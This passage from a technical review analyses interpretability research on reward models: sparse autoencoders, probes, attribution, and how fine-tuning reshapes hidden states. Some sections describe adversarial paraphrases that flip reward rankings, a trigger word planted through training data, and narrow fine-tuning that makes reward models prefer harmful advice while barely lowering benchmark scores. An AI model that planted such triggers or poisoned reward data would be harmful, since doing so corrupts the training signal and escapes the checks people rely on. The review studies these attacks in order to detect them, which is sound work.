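| Mathematics | 63.9 | 60.1 |
| Safety | 91.3 | 94.2 |
| Focus | 96.0 | 94.1 |
| Ties | 79.6 | 71.7 |
| Average | 73.6 | 71.8 |

SARM had the highest average in the study, ahead of GPT-4.1, which averaged 72.3. Most of its lead over the Skywork model came from Ties, a category that tests how models score several equally valid answers.

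### SparseRM: a small head on selected directions

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SparseRM*, froze the whole backbone and used existing autoencoders for Gemma and Llama. Their method has four steps:

1. For each entry, it computes the share of chosen answers and the share of rejected answers in which the entry is active at the last token. An entry active in 40% of chosen and 10% of rejected answers has a difference of 0.3.
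2. It keeps the 128 entries that most favour chosen answers and the 128 that most favour rejected ones.
3. It computes the dot product of h with each of these entries' decoder directions, which gives 256 numbers.
4. A small network with one hidden layer turns those numbers into a score. Its loss is max(0, γ − (r_chosen − r_rejected)), which reaches zero once the chosen answer leads by the margin γ.

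The head trained on about 1,000 comparisons per task and had less than 1% as many trainable parameters as the usual methods. With Gemma 2 9B, it correctly ranked 94.4% of general safety pairs, 90.2% of pairs from adversarial prompts and 93.6% of truthfulness pairs. Of the five reward models tested, it was the most accurate on truthfulness and beat most of the others on the other two tasks. All five had equally little data. With more comparisons, the frozen backbone could become a handicap, as it did in the GRM experiments.

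SparseRM's score is harder to interpret than SARM's. A dot product is usually nonzero even when its entry is inactive, and it also reflects other features that overlap with the same direction. The head then combines all 256 dot products nonlinearly, so no single weight measures how much a direction contributes.

### Using entries to clean preference data

An autoencoder can also help find faulty comparisons. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained Llama reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety comparisons. They then trained an autoencoder with 16,384 entries on each model's hidden states, using web text first and then the safety data.

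For each entry i, they added up its activation over all the chosen answers (a⁺) and all the rejected ones (a⁻), and computed

s_i = (a⁺ − a⁻) / (a⁺ + a⁻ + C)

where C is the average of a⁺ + a⁻ over all entries. If C is 100, an entry with totals of 300 and 100 has a contrast of 0.4, while a rare entry with totals of 3 and 1 has only 0.02. Without C, both would have 0.5. GPT-4o rated the safety relevance of the entries with the largest contrasts, positive or negative, and the researchers kept 32 with the top rating.

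The method then gives each comparison a safety score. For each answer, it adds the activations of the selected entries with positive contrasts, subtracts those with negative contrasts, and divides by the answer's length. The safety score is the chosen answer's result minus the rejected answer's. The researchers removed the lowest-scoring comparisons and trained new reward models on the rest. Deliberately corrupting labels based on the same ranking lowered safety accuracy but left chat accuracy largely intact.

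Removing 4% of the data with SAFER raised accuracy on RewardBench's Safety category from 92.3% to 94.2% for the smaller model and from 94.9% to 96.5% for the larger one. Removing a random 4% gave 93.0% and 94.3%. Removing 10% with SAFER gave smaller gains, to 93.4% and 95.8%. Shi and colleagues suggest that larger cuts also discard rare, informative cases. Chance may explain part of the pattern, because the smaller model's accuracy varied between 91.2% and 93.0% under random removal. The paper also reports two different accuracies for the larger model at 8% removal, 95.95% and 94.83%.

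A low safety score doesn't always indicate a wrong label. In one pair, the user asks how to "poison the atmosphere" in a story. The chosen answer gives writing advice and the rejected one refuses, yet the pair scores −1.39. The label is reasonable, and the pair could teach a model not to refuse harmless requests. Another pair scores −2.28 because the chosen answer helps the user misuse someone's personal information, which looks like a labelling error. Removing pairs by score alone could discard useful pairs like the first along with mislabelled ones like the second.

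### Rewording that flips a preference

*SAFER* changes the training data, but researchers can also apply autoencoders to a finished reward model. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) examines models that reverse their ranking after a rewording that shouldn't change people's preference. The researchers took pairs that a model ranked correctly and had GPT-4o reword the parts the score was most sensitive to, for up to 15 rounds, until the ranking flipped.

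On human-labelled Helpful-Harmless pairs, a deliberate search for paraphrases flipped 41% of the rankings that Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had got right. Ordinary paraphrases would probably flip fewer. Skywork is a strong conventional model, and its six RewardBench 2 category scores average 83.0, well above SARM's 73.6. The study reports no human check that the better reply in each pair was still better after rewriting. In one example, the rewritten version of the better reply to someone who describes heavy drinking begins with "Wow", which some people might find less considerate.

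The researchers trained an autoencoder on a middle layer of each reward model and averaged each entry's activation over an answer's tokens. They compared the size of the gap between the chosen and rejected answers before and after rewording. An entry is unstable if its average gap changes by more than a threshold, and stable if the change is below a second, smaller threshold. For example, if the upper threshold is 0.5, an entry whose gap grows from 0.1 to 0.9 is unstable. Most entries changed very little, while a small group changed a lot. The values in the raw hidden states did not separate as clearly into these two groups.

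A classifier trained on the gaps between entries distinguished original Skywork pairs from reworded ones with 94.6% accuracy, compared with 50.9% for one trained on raw hidden states. This advantage may not depend on the entries being readable. The encoder processes each token before averaging, so a brief spike at one word can survive, whereas averaging raw hidden states may cancel it. An encoder with random weights would test this explanation. The classifier may also have learned GPT-4o's style, since its accuracy fell to 72.5% when Claude wrote the paraphrases, compared with 53.5% for raw hidden states.

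The study tests two ways to restore the original rankings:

- **Steering** replaces the hidden state with its reconstruction and removes almost all of the contribution from the 200 entries whose activation had risen most under rewording. The remaining layers then compute the score as usual.
- **Correction** leaves the reward model unchanged and adds a second score, computed by a linear head on all the entries. The head trains on reworded pairs with the right order, plus a penalty on any correction to the original pairs.

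The table gives accuracy in percent for the paraphrase experiment on Helpful-Harmless. By construction, the unmodified models rank every original pair correctly and every reworded pair wrongly.

| Model | Method | Original pairs | Reworded pairs | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 8B | None | 100 | 0 | 87.0 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | Steering | 85.8 | 29.5 | 81.4 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | Correction | 93.8 | 20.5 | 87.1 |
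| Skywork, Qwen 4B | None | 100 | 0 | 83.0 |
| Skywork, Qwen 4B | Steering | 76.8 | 44.0 | 59.6 |
| Skywork, Qwen 4B | Correction | 93.5 | 33.3 | 83.0 |

(The 87.0 for the Llama model gives larger categories more weight, unlike the average of 83.0 above.)

Correction is the better choice for general use because it barely affects RewardBench 2 scores, but it still leaves most reworded pairs in the wrong order. It worked much better when the researchers had flipped the ranking by adding stock warnings to good answers and endorsements to bad ones, restoring the correct order in 81.3% of pairs for the Llama model and 95.2% for the Qwen model. With warnings and endorsements that were not in its training data, it restored 68.7% of pairs for the Llama model.

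A control on a different reward model raises doubts about steering. Removing the 200 selected entries restored the original ranking in 35.4% of reworded pairs, but removing 200 random entries restored it in 34.8%. The search for a paraphrase stopped as soon as the ranking flipped, so many pairs probably had nearly tied scores, and almost any disturbance could flip some of them back. The researchers attribute the result to paraphrases spreading their effect over many entries. For a trigger word planted through that model's training data, removing the selected entries restored the ranking in 95.1% of pairs, compared with 14.1% for random entries.

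### Names that don't fit the entries

An entry's name is a guess based on examples, and some published examples don't fit. SARM's entry for "ethical considerations" is also active on "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask", so its positive weight may partly reward a stock closing line. A passage about reusable code appears under both "calculations and programming" and "general advice". Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some entries have unclear meanings.

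The best evidence for automatic labels comes from *SAFER*. People and GPT-4o rated the safety relevance of 500 random entries on a five-point scale. Their ratings matched for more than 80% of the entries and never differed by more than two points. But both based their ratings on the same selected passages, so their agreement doesn't show what else activates an entry. They also rated only relevance to safety, which does not determine whether an entry should raise or lower the score.

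That second question matters for the entry with the largest contrast in *SAFER*. GPT-4o described it as content that promotes or engages in harmful and discriminatory themes. Yet its contrast is +0.59, so it was more active in chosen answers than in rejected ones. It may respond to any discussion of harm, including refusals. A person who trusted the description and gave the entry a negative weight could penalize safe answers.

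SARM's second stage adds another risk because the backbone changes while the encoder stays fixed, and no reconstruction loss keeps the new hidden states close to those on which the autoencoder was trained. The preference loss can train the backbone to activate a positively weighted entry whenever an answer is likely to win, for whatever reason. After this stage, GPT-4o named the entries, so the names describe the final model, but the entries may have become less specific during the stage.

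### What the reconstruction leaves out

A few active entries cannot preserve everything in h. Liu and colleagues measured the effect on accuracy by giving the same kind of reward head different inputs from Gemma 2 9B. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Input to the head | General safety | Adversarial prompts | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full hidden state | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |
| Dot products with selected directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
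| Dot products with random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Values of the selected entries | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |

Using the entries themselves lowers accuracy by about two points compared with using the full hidden state. SparseRM recovers nearly all of this loss by using h in its dot products. Random directions did about as well as the selected entries, so most of the accuracy comes from information that is easy to extract from this backbone.

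Steering may have hurt the Qwen model much more. Its RewardBench 2 score fell from 83.0 to between 57.9 and 59.8 in all four experiments, even though the researchers chose the entries to remove separately each time. Such similar losses suggest that replacing h with its reconstruction caused most of the drop. A run with the reconstruction alone, and no entries removed, would show whether it did.

SARM can compensate because its backbone trains with the encoder in place and can learn to put useful information into the entries. In a smaller version, cutting the number of active entries from 240 to 48 lowered the RewardBench 2 average only from 62.9 to 62.0.

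### Whether readable features make a better score

A score that is easy to explain can still be wrong. The main evidence that SARM's approach has a benefit is that the average fell from 73.6 to 68.4 when a randomly initialized layer of the same size replaced the pretrained encoder. An autoencoder trained on every token, rather than only on sentence endings, gave 71.5. Pretraining the encoder therefore helped, but these comparisons don't show that sparsity or readability did. Zhang and colleagues did not test an ordinary linear head on the same half of the backbone, which would be the most direct comparison.

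SparseRM was no more accurate than a head on the full hidden state, but filtering a language model's training data with SparseRM led to slightly higher scores. The language model scored 79.9% on general safety with SparseRM filtering and 78.7% with filtering by the full-state head. The scores were 60.4% and 59.5% on adversarial prompts, and 65.2% and 64.9% on truthfulness questions.

Liu and colleagues credit features that change less between the training answers and the language model's own answers. Their evidence is that dot products differ less between the two kinds of answers than hidden states do. This is weak evidence, because dot products that hardly varied between any two answers would also look similar and would be useless for ranking them.

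*SAFER* gives a more practical reason to use the entries. When the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rate the comparisons directly and removed the lowest-rated 4%, the smaller model's safety accuracy was 92.6%, compared with 94.2% when they used the entries. The entries may therefore reveal problems that a language model misses when it rates the text alone.

Readable features could also be worth having at equal accuracy if they helped people find and correct faults, but none of these four studies tested whether they do. Researchers could test this by training SARM on data in which a planted phrase marks the chosen answers, then asking people who don't know about the phrase to find the responsible entry and set its weight to zero.

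## Measuring what the features encode

A probe is a small classifier that takes the frozen hidden state h as its only input. Researchers use it to test whether h encodes a property they chose in advance, whereas they name an autoencoder's entries only after training. If a probe can predict whether new answers are correct, h encodes correctness, or something that usually goes with it, in a form the probe can use.

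### A benchmark of six probes

In November 2025, *Probing Preference Representations* introduced MRMBench, a benchmark that tests for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. It uses answers that already had ratings for these properties. The researchers tested each property in three steps:

1. They merged the ratings into two classes, such as harmful and harmless, or into three for a harder version.
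2. They froze the reward model and computed h at the last token of each answer.
3. They trained a linear classifier on roughly 10,000 to 15,000 answers and measured its accuracy on about 1,000 others.

The table gives accuracy in percent on the two-class version. GPM-Llama is a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and RM-Gemma is a reward model with 2 billion parameters.

| Model | Harmless | Helpful | Correct | Coherent | Complex | Verbose | Average |
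|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPM-Llama | 90.9 | 71.1 | 72.6 | 69.9 | 91.1 | 82.2 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 80.4 | 66.3 | 69.4 | 67.0 | 89.1 | 79.1 | 75.2 |
| RM-Gemma | 54.5 | 71.7 | 74.5 | 72.5 | 90.9 | 82.2 | 74.4 |

The researchers conclude from comparisons like the one between the first two rows that training on preferences makes h encode these properties better. They also find that no model does well on all six.

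The third row casts doubt on how much these accuracies mean. The paper's six results for UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, are almost exactly RM-Gemma's in a different order, probably because a column was shifted. Two such different models are unlikely to match on six tasks unless both sets of probes always picked the more common class. If they did, that strategy scores about 74.4% on average, GPM-Llama's lead comes almost entirely from harmlessness, and its probes for helpfulness, correctness and coherence do slightly worse than the strategy.

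This kind of low accuracy doesn't prove that h lacks the property. A probe can detect correctness fairly well and still be less accurate than always guessing the more common class, if it picks the rarer class too often. Measuring accuracy separately for each class and averaging the results would remove this problem, which matters most for complexity and verbosity, where one class makes up 87% and 75% of the training answers, respectively.

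### The link to policy training

The researchers also tested whether probe accuracy predicts how useful a reward model is. They trained ten reward models, using two Llama backbones and between 50,000 and 400,000 comparisons, and then trained a policy on each one. Average probe accuracy correlated at 0.89 with the policies' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, compared with 0.78 for accuracy on RM-Bench and 0.34 for RewardBench. The correlation remained strong when people judged answers to 200 prompts for coherence, complexity and verbosity.

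However, the ten models differ only in backbone and amount of data. More data and a larger backbone could improve both the probes and the policies without one causing the other. The result doesn't show that MRMBench can rank reward models from different developers.

A second experiment used hidden states to filter answers during policy training. For each property, the researchers computed the centre of each class in h. They skipped the policy update for any answer whose hidden state was a distance of more than 140 from every centre. The policy's win rate rose from 57.3% to 62.5%, while skipping the same number of answers at random gave 54.3%.

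The researchers interpret a short distance to a centre as a sign that the reward relies on that property. A variant in their appendix suggests a simpler explanation, that the distance mainly measures how familiar an answer is, as InfoRM's distance penalty does. The variant had a single centre per property, so the classes no longer mattered, yet its win rate was 63.0%, compared with 63.5% for two centres in the same set of runs.

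### Information that the score ignores

A probe can show that h contains a piece of information, but the reward head may not use it. In toy model A, the head gives length no weight, so padding an answer doesn't change its score, even though a probe could predict length perfectly from h.

A linear probe can also miss information that h encodes nonlinearly, as CausalRM's linear adversary could.

To show that the score depends on a property, researchers must intervene and see whether the score changes. They can edit the property in the text, as in the test that changed the final answers of mathematics solutions, or change the hidden states directly.

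### Following the score through the layers

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, released a software library in April that starts from the head's weights w. In a language model, each layer adds two vectors to a running total. One comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the other from an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. If e is the starting vector and a_ℓ and m_ℓ are the two additions at layer ℓ, then

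h = e + Σ (a_ℓ + m_ℓ)

r = w·e + Σ (w·a_ℓ + w·m_ℓ)

Each term of the second sum is one component's contribution to the score, and calculating these contributions is known as attribution. The contributions are approximate because the formula leaves out a normalization step that rescales h before it reaches the head.

Stopping the sum at each layer gives a provisional score for that layer. The library compares these scores for the chosen and rejected answers and records the first layer where the gap between them reaches half its final value.

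Nadaf applied this to Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, two 32-layer reward models, using about 695 RewardBench pairs per model. In Skywork-Reward, the gap reached half its final value about 90% of the way through the layers, whether the pairs tested helpfulness, safety, correctness or verbosity. In ArmoRM, this happened between 64% and 78% of the way through on average, and the point varied much more between pairs.

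Nadaf attributes the difference to the design of ArmoRM, which scores 19 objectives and weights them according to the prompt. But the library replaces the 19 directions with their average, so its provisional scores for ArmoRM only approximate what the model computes. Some of the variation may come from that approximation.

Attribution assigned most of the score to the end of both networks. The last layer's MLP was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of every 200 pairs.

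### When attribution and patching disagree

Activation patching tests whether a component causes the preference, which a large contribution alone doesn't prove. The library runs the model on the chosen answer, replaces one component's output with the output it produced on the rejected answer, runs the remaining layers, and measures the change in the score.

Nadaf patched all 64 components for one pair per property and compared the size of each effect with the size of the component's contribution. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

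| Model | Helpfulness | Correctness | Safety | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward | −0.445 | −0.255 | −0.067 | −0.256 |
| ArmoRM | −0.282 | 0.125 | 0.075 | −0.027 |

On Skywork-Reward's helpfulness pair, the MLPs in the last three layers made the largest contributions (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91), but patching them had almost no effect. Patching had the largest effects in the first two layers, with 30.31 for the first MLP. Nadaf's explanation is that other paths through the network compensate when a late component changes, while nothing can make up for damage to an early one.

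That explanation can't apply to the last MLP. Only the normalization step comes after it, so replacing its output at the scored token should change the score by roughly the MLP's contribution. A near-zero effect suggests the patch never reached the scored token. The library copies activations only up to the length of the shorter text, so it misses the scored token whenever the chosen answer is longer.

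The large early effects are also hard to interpret. Past the prompt, the same position usually holds different words in the two answers, so patching an early layer mixes two different texts. An effect of 30 is nearly five times the average score gap of 6.4 on helpfulness pairs, which suggests that the patched hidden states resemble neither answer. Nadaf acknowledges that patching can create such states and that one pair per property is a small sample. Attribution and patching measure different things, but these results don't establish how far they disagree in reward models.

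The library can also compare w with the direction of a concept, computed from pairs of answers that differ in that concept. In Skywork-Reward, all six concept directions had positive cosine similarities with w, from 0.245 for hedging to 0.340 for agreement. Confidence is nearly the opposite of hedging but also had a positive similarity, 0.261, so the directions may share something unrelated to the concepts they are named after. When the researcher scored two pairs of answers that differed in confidence, Skywork-Reward preferred the less confident version. Two pairs are weak evidence, but the conflict with confidence's positive similarity is a reason to test a concept on real text before trusting its direction.

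### How narrow fine-tuning changes the geometry

Researchers can also measure how far apart a model places two kinds of answer. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) fine-tuned two strong Skywork reward models, one built on Llama 3.1 8B and one on Qwen3 8B. Each run used 1,000 comparisons from a single domain, medical or financial advice, with the harmful answer labelled as chosen. A control run used medical comparisons in which both answers were sound and the politer one was labelled as chosen. The researchers assigned the labels themselves rather than collecting human judgements.

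They then tested the models on 799 new pairs from eight domains. Each pair had one sound and one harmful answer. The table shows the results for the Llama-based model. An angle to w below 90° gives a positive score. The preference rates exclude the training domain, so the control's rate covers the seven domains other than medicine.

| Measure | Before | Politeness control | Medical | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
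| Angle between sound and harmful answers, scored token | 27.6° | 4.0° | 3.5° | 4.0° |
| Same angle, averaged over the answer's tokens | 28.9° | 23.9° | 22.3° | 22.5° |
| Average sound answer's angle to w | 77.9° | 89.9° | 90.0° | 90.3° |
| Average harmful answer's angle to w | 92.8° | 91.1° | 89.0° | 88.9° |
| Harmful answer preferred, held-out domains | 0% | 7.7% | 86.0% | 97.3% |
| RewardBench 2 average | 83.8 | not given | 78.5 | 79.0 |

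(Another table in the paper gives 94.9% for the financial run, but the results for the individual domains average 97.3%.)

All three runs moved the hidden states at the scored token closer together. The length of these vectors stayed at about 145, so an angle of 27.6° between them corresponds to a distance of about 70, and 3.5° to about 9. The states at other tokens changed much less, and much of the difference between sound and harmful answers therefore remained in the network. The Qwen-based model showed the same pattern, with the angle falling from 31.3° to about 12° in the harmful runs and to 8° in the control.

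Compression alone didn't invert the preference. In the control, sound answers stayed closer in angle to w than harmful ones, and the model still ranked most pairs correctly. In the harmful runs, the harmful answers were closer to w. The head was free to change but turned by less than half a degree in every run, so training changed the ranking by moving the hidden states.

The rotation describes the inversion more than it explains it, because a score equals the length of w times the length of h times the cosine of the angle between them. When the length of h barely differs between two answers, the one with the smaller angle must have the higher score. The measurement also shows that neither the head nor the lengths of the hidden states caused the change.

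### What caused the compression

Puri and Prakash attribute the compression to narrow fine-tuning of reward models in general, because it also appears in the harmless control. Another possible cause is the training loss, which in every run included a penalty that keeps scores centred on zero. In its usual form, the penalty is 0.01 times the square of the sum of the two scores.

Before fine-tuning, sound answers in the test pairs scored about 30 on average. If the control's training answers scored about the same, each pair added 0.01 × 60² = 36 to the loss, while the Bradley–Terry loss for a near tie is about 0.7. In that case, the control would at first mostly have trained the model to lower its scores. The average score of sound answers did fall to 0.1.

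The penalty depends only on the scores, so it can't directly explain all of the compression. Differences along w made up roughly a third of the squared distance between sound and harmful states, but nearly all of the total squared distance disappeared. Side effects of changing the backbone's shared weights could account for the rest. Repeating the control without the penalty would show how much compression comes from fine-tuning alone.

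The researchers also found that compression comes before the shift in preferences towards harm. After 10 of the 63 training steps, the gap between the Llama-based model's two angles to w had shrunk by about 70%, but the model preferred the harmful answer in only 8% of pairs after medical training and 3% after financial training. Some of this is unavoidable, since a score gap has to shrink to zero before it can change sign, but the angle between the two hidden states didn't have to shrink. The ordinary Llama chat model's preferences shifted towards harm without compression. When the researchers trained it on the same harmful comparisons with direct preference optimization, that angle grew from 19° to over 50°, and the share of pairs in which the model gave the harmful answer a higher likelihood rose from 25% to about 70%.

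### Why the accuracy benchmark changed so little

Harmful training reversed nearly all of the Llama-based model's preferences about advice, but lowered its RewardBench 2 average by only 5.3 points in the medical run and 4.8 in the financial run. Both versions still scored above the unmodified Qwen-based model's 77.9, so someone choosing a reward model by its average would have picked either harmful version over the Qwen-based one.

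Accuracy in the Safety category fell more, by 11.0 and 6.6 points, but was still 85.3% and 89.8%. Those scores may be accurate, since the models had learned to prefer plausible but harmful advice, which is narrower than preferring harm in general. On pairs built around eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, they chose the harmful answer 17% and 37% of the time.

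Accuracy can therefore miss a reversed preference if the test contains few answers of the affected kind. It also depends only on which answer scores highest, so it can't show that the spread of scores on RewardBench 2 had shrunk by a factor of three to six. Measuring the spread or the angles would reveal a change, but it would also reveal one in the control. Telling the harmful runs from the control required pairs of sound and harmful advice.

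The control still preferred the harmful answer in 9.5% of pairs across all eight domains, perhaps because the politer training answers and the harmful test answers both contained more hedging. Almost every configuration was run only once, both reward models came from the same developer, and the researchers did not train a policy on the altered models.

### Using hidden states to train a policy

With a linear head, h contains much more information than the score. *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (Li, Fu and Guo, June 2026) tests whether this additional information is useful for training a policy.

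They built on methods such as GRPO, in which the policy writes several answers to each prompt and the reward model scores them. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

Their method, GraphAE, adjusts the scores before computing the advantages. It assumes that answers with similar hidden states should have similar scores, so a large difference between them is probably noise. The similarity of answers i and j is

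K_ij = exp(−‖h_i − h_j‖² / 2s²)

where s is the median distance between answers in the group. The adjusted scores are

r̃ = (I + λL)⁻¹ r

where r lists the original scores, I is the identity matrix and λ sets the amount of smoothing. L has −K_ij in each off-diagonal position, and its diagonal entries make every row sum to zero.

Suppose two answers score 2 and −1, their similarity is 0.5, and λ is 1. If no other answer is close to them, their adjusted scores are 1.25 and −0.25. A third answer that resembles neither keeps its score of 0.5.

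The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B policies on eight answers per prompt, with a Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B. GraphAE raised the win rate of the Qwen policy trained with GRPO from 51.5% to 57.8% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 36.3% to 42.9%, while its MT-Bench score barely changed (7.84 and 7.85 out of 10). The Llama policy gained less, rising from 34.9% to 37.6% on AlpacaEval. GPT models judged all the answers.

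The most informative experiments changed where the similarities came from:

- **Scores.** Similarities based on score differences gave about the same results as ordinary GRPO.
- **The policy's hidden states.** These gave a moderate improvement.
- **Shuffled hidden states.** Assigning the reward model's hidden states to the wrong answers made the policy worse than ordinary GRPO.

The reward model's hidden states therefore held useful information that its scores lacked, and the gain didn't come from smoothing alone. Some of this information is probably about general similarity between texts, since the policy's own hidden states also helped.

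As another control, Li and colleagues moved every score towards the group average by the same proportion, which gave little or no benefit. This control is less useful than it looks because GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, so uniform shrinking leaves the advantages essentially unchanged. Different amounts of shrinking still produced AlpacaEval results between 34.5% and 36.4%. If the code follows the printed formula, that spread is mostly noise between runs. GraphAE's gain for Qwen is several times larger than the spread, but its gain of 2.7 points for the Llama policy is not much larger.

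GraphAE also worked with two other reward models. The Arena-Hard gain for Qwen with GRPO was 5.8 points using a Skywork model built on Qwen3 and 2.9 points using Eurus-RM. Eurus-RM also had the weakest correlation between hidden-state distances and score differences (0.71, compared with 0.86 and 0.87 for the Skywork models). Three models are too few to establish that this correlation predicts the gain.

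Prompts with widely varying scores appeared to benefit most. The average reward rose by 10.4 on prompts whose scores had a standard deviation above 7.5 under ordinary GRPO, and fell slightly on those with a standard deviation below 5. Regression to the mean may account for part of the rise, because a group with an unusually wide spread often contains a few very low scores that a new sample wouldn't repeat.

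GraphAE uses hidden states from the scored token, where Puri and Prakash found the compression. Its main experiments also used the same Llama-based reward model that Puri and Prakash fine-tuned. A short fine-tuning run could therefore remove much of the information GraphAE depends on while lowering benchmark accuracy by only a few points. Averaging the hidden states over the answer's tokens might preserve more of that information, but Li and colleagues tested only the last token.
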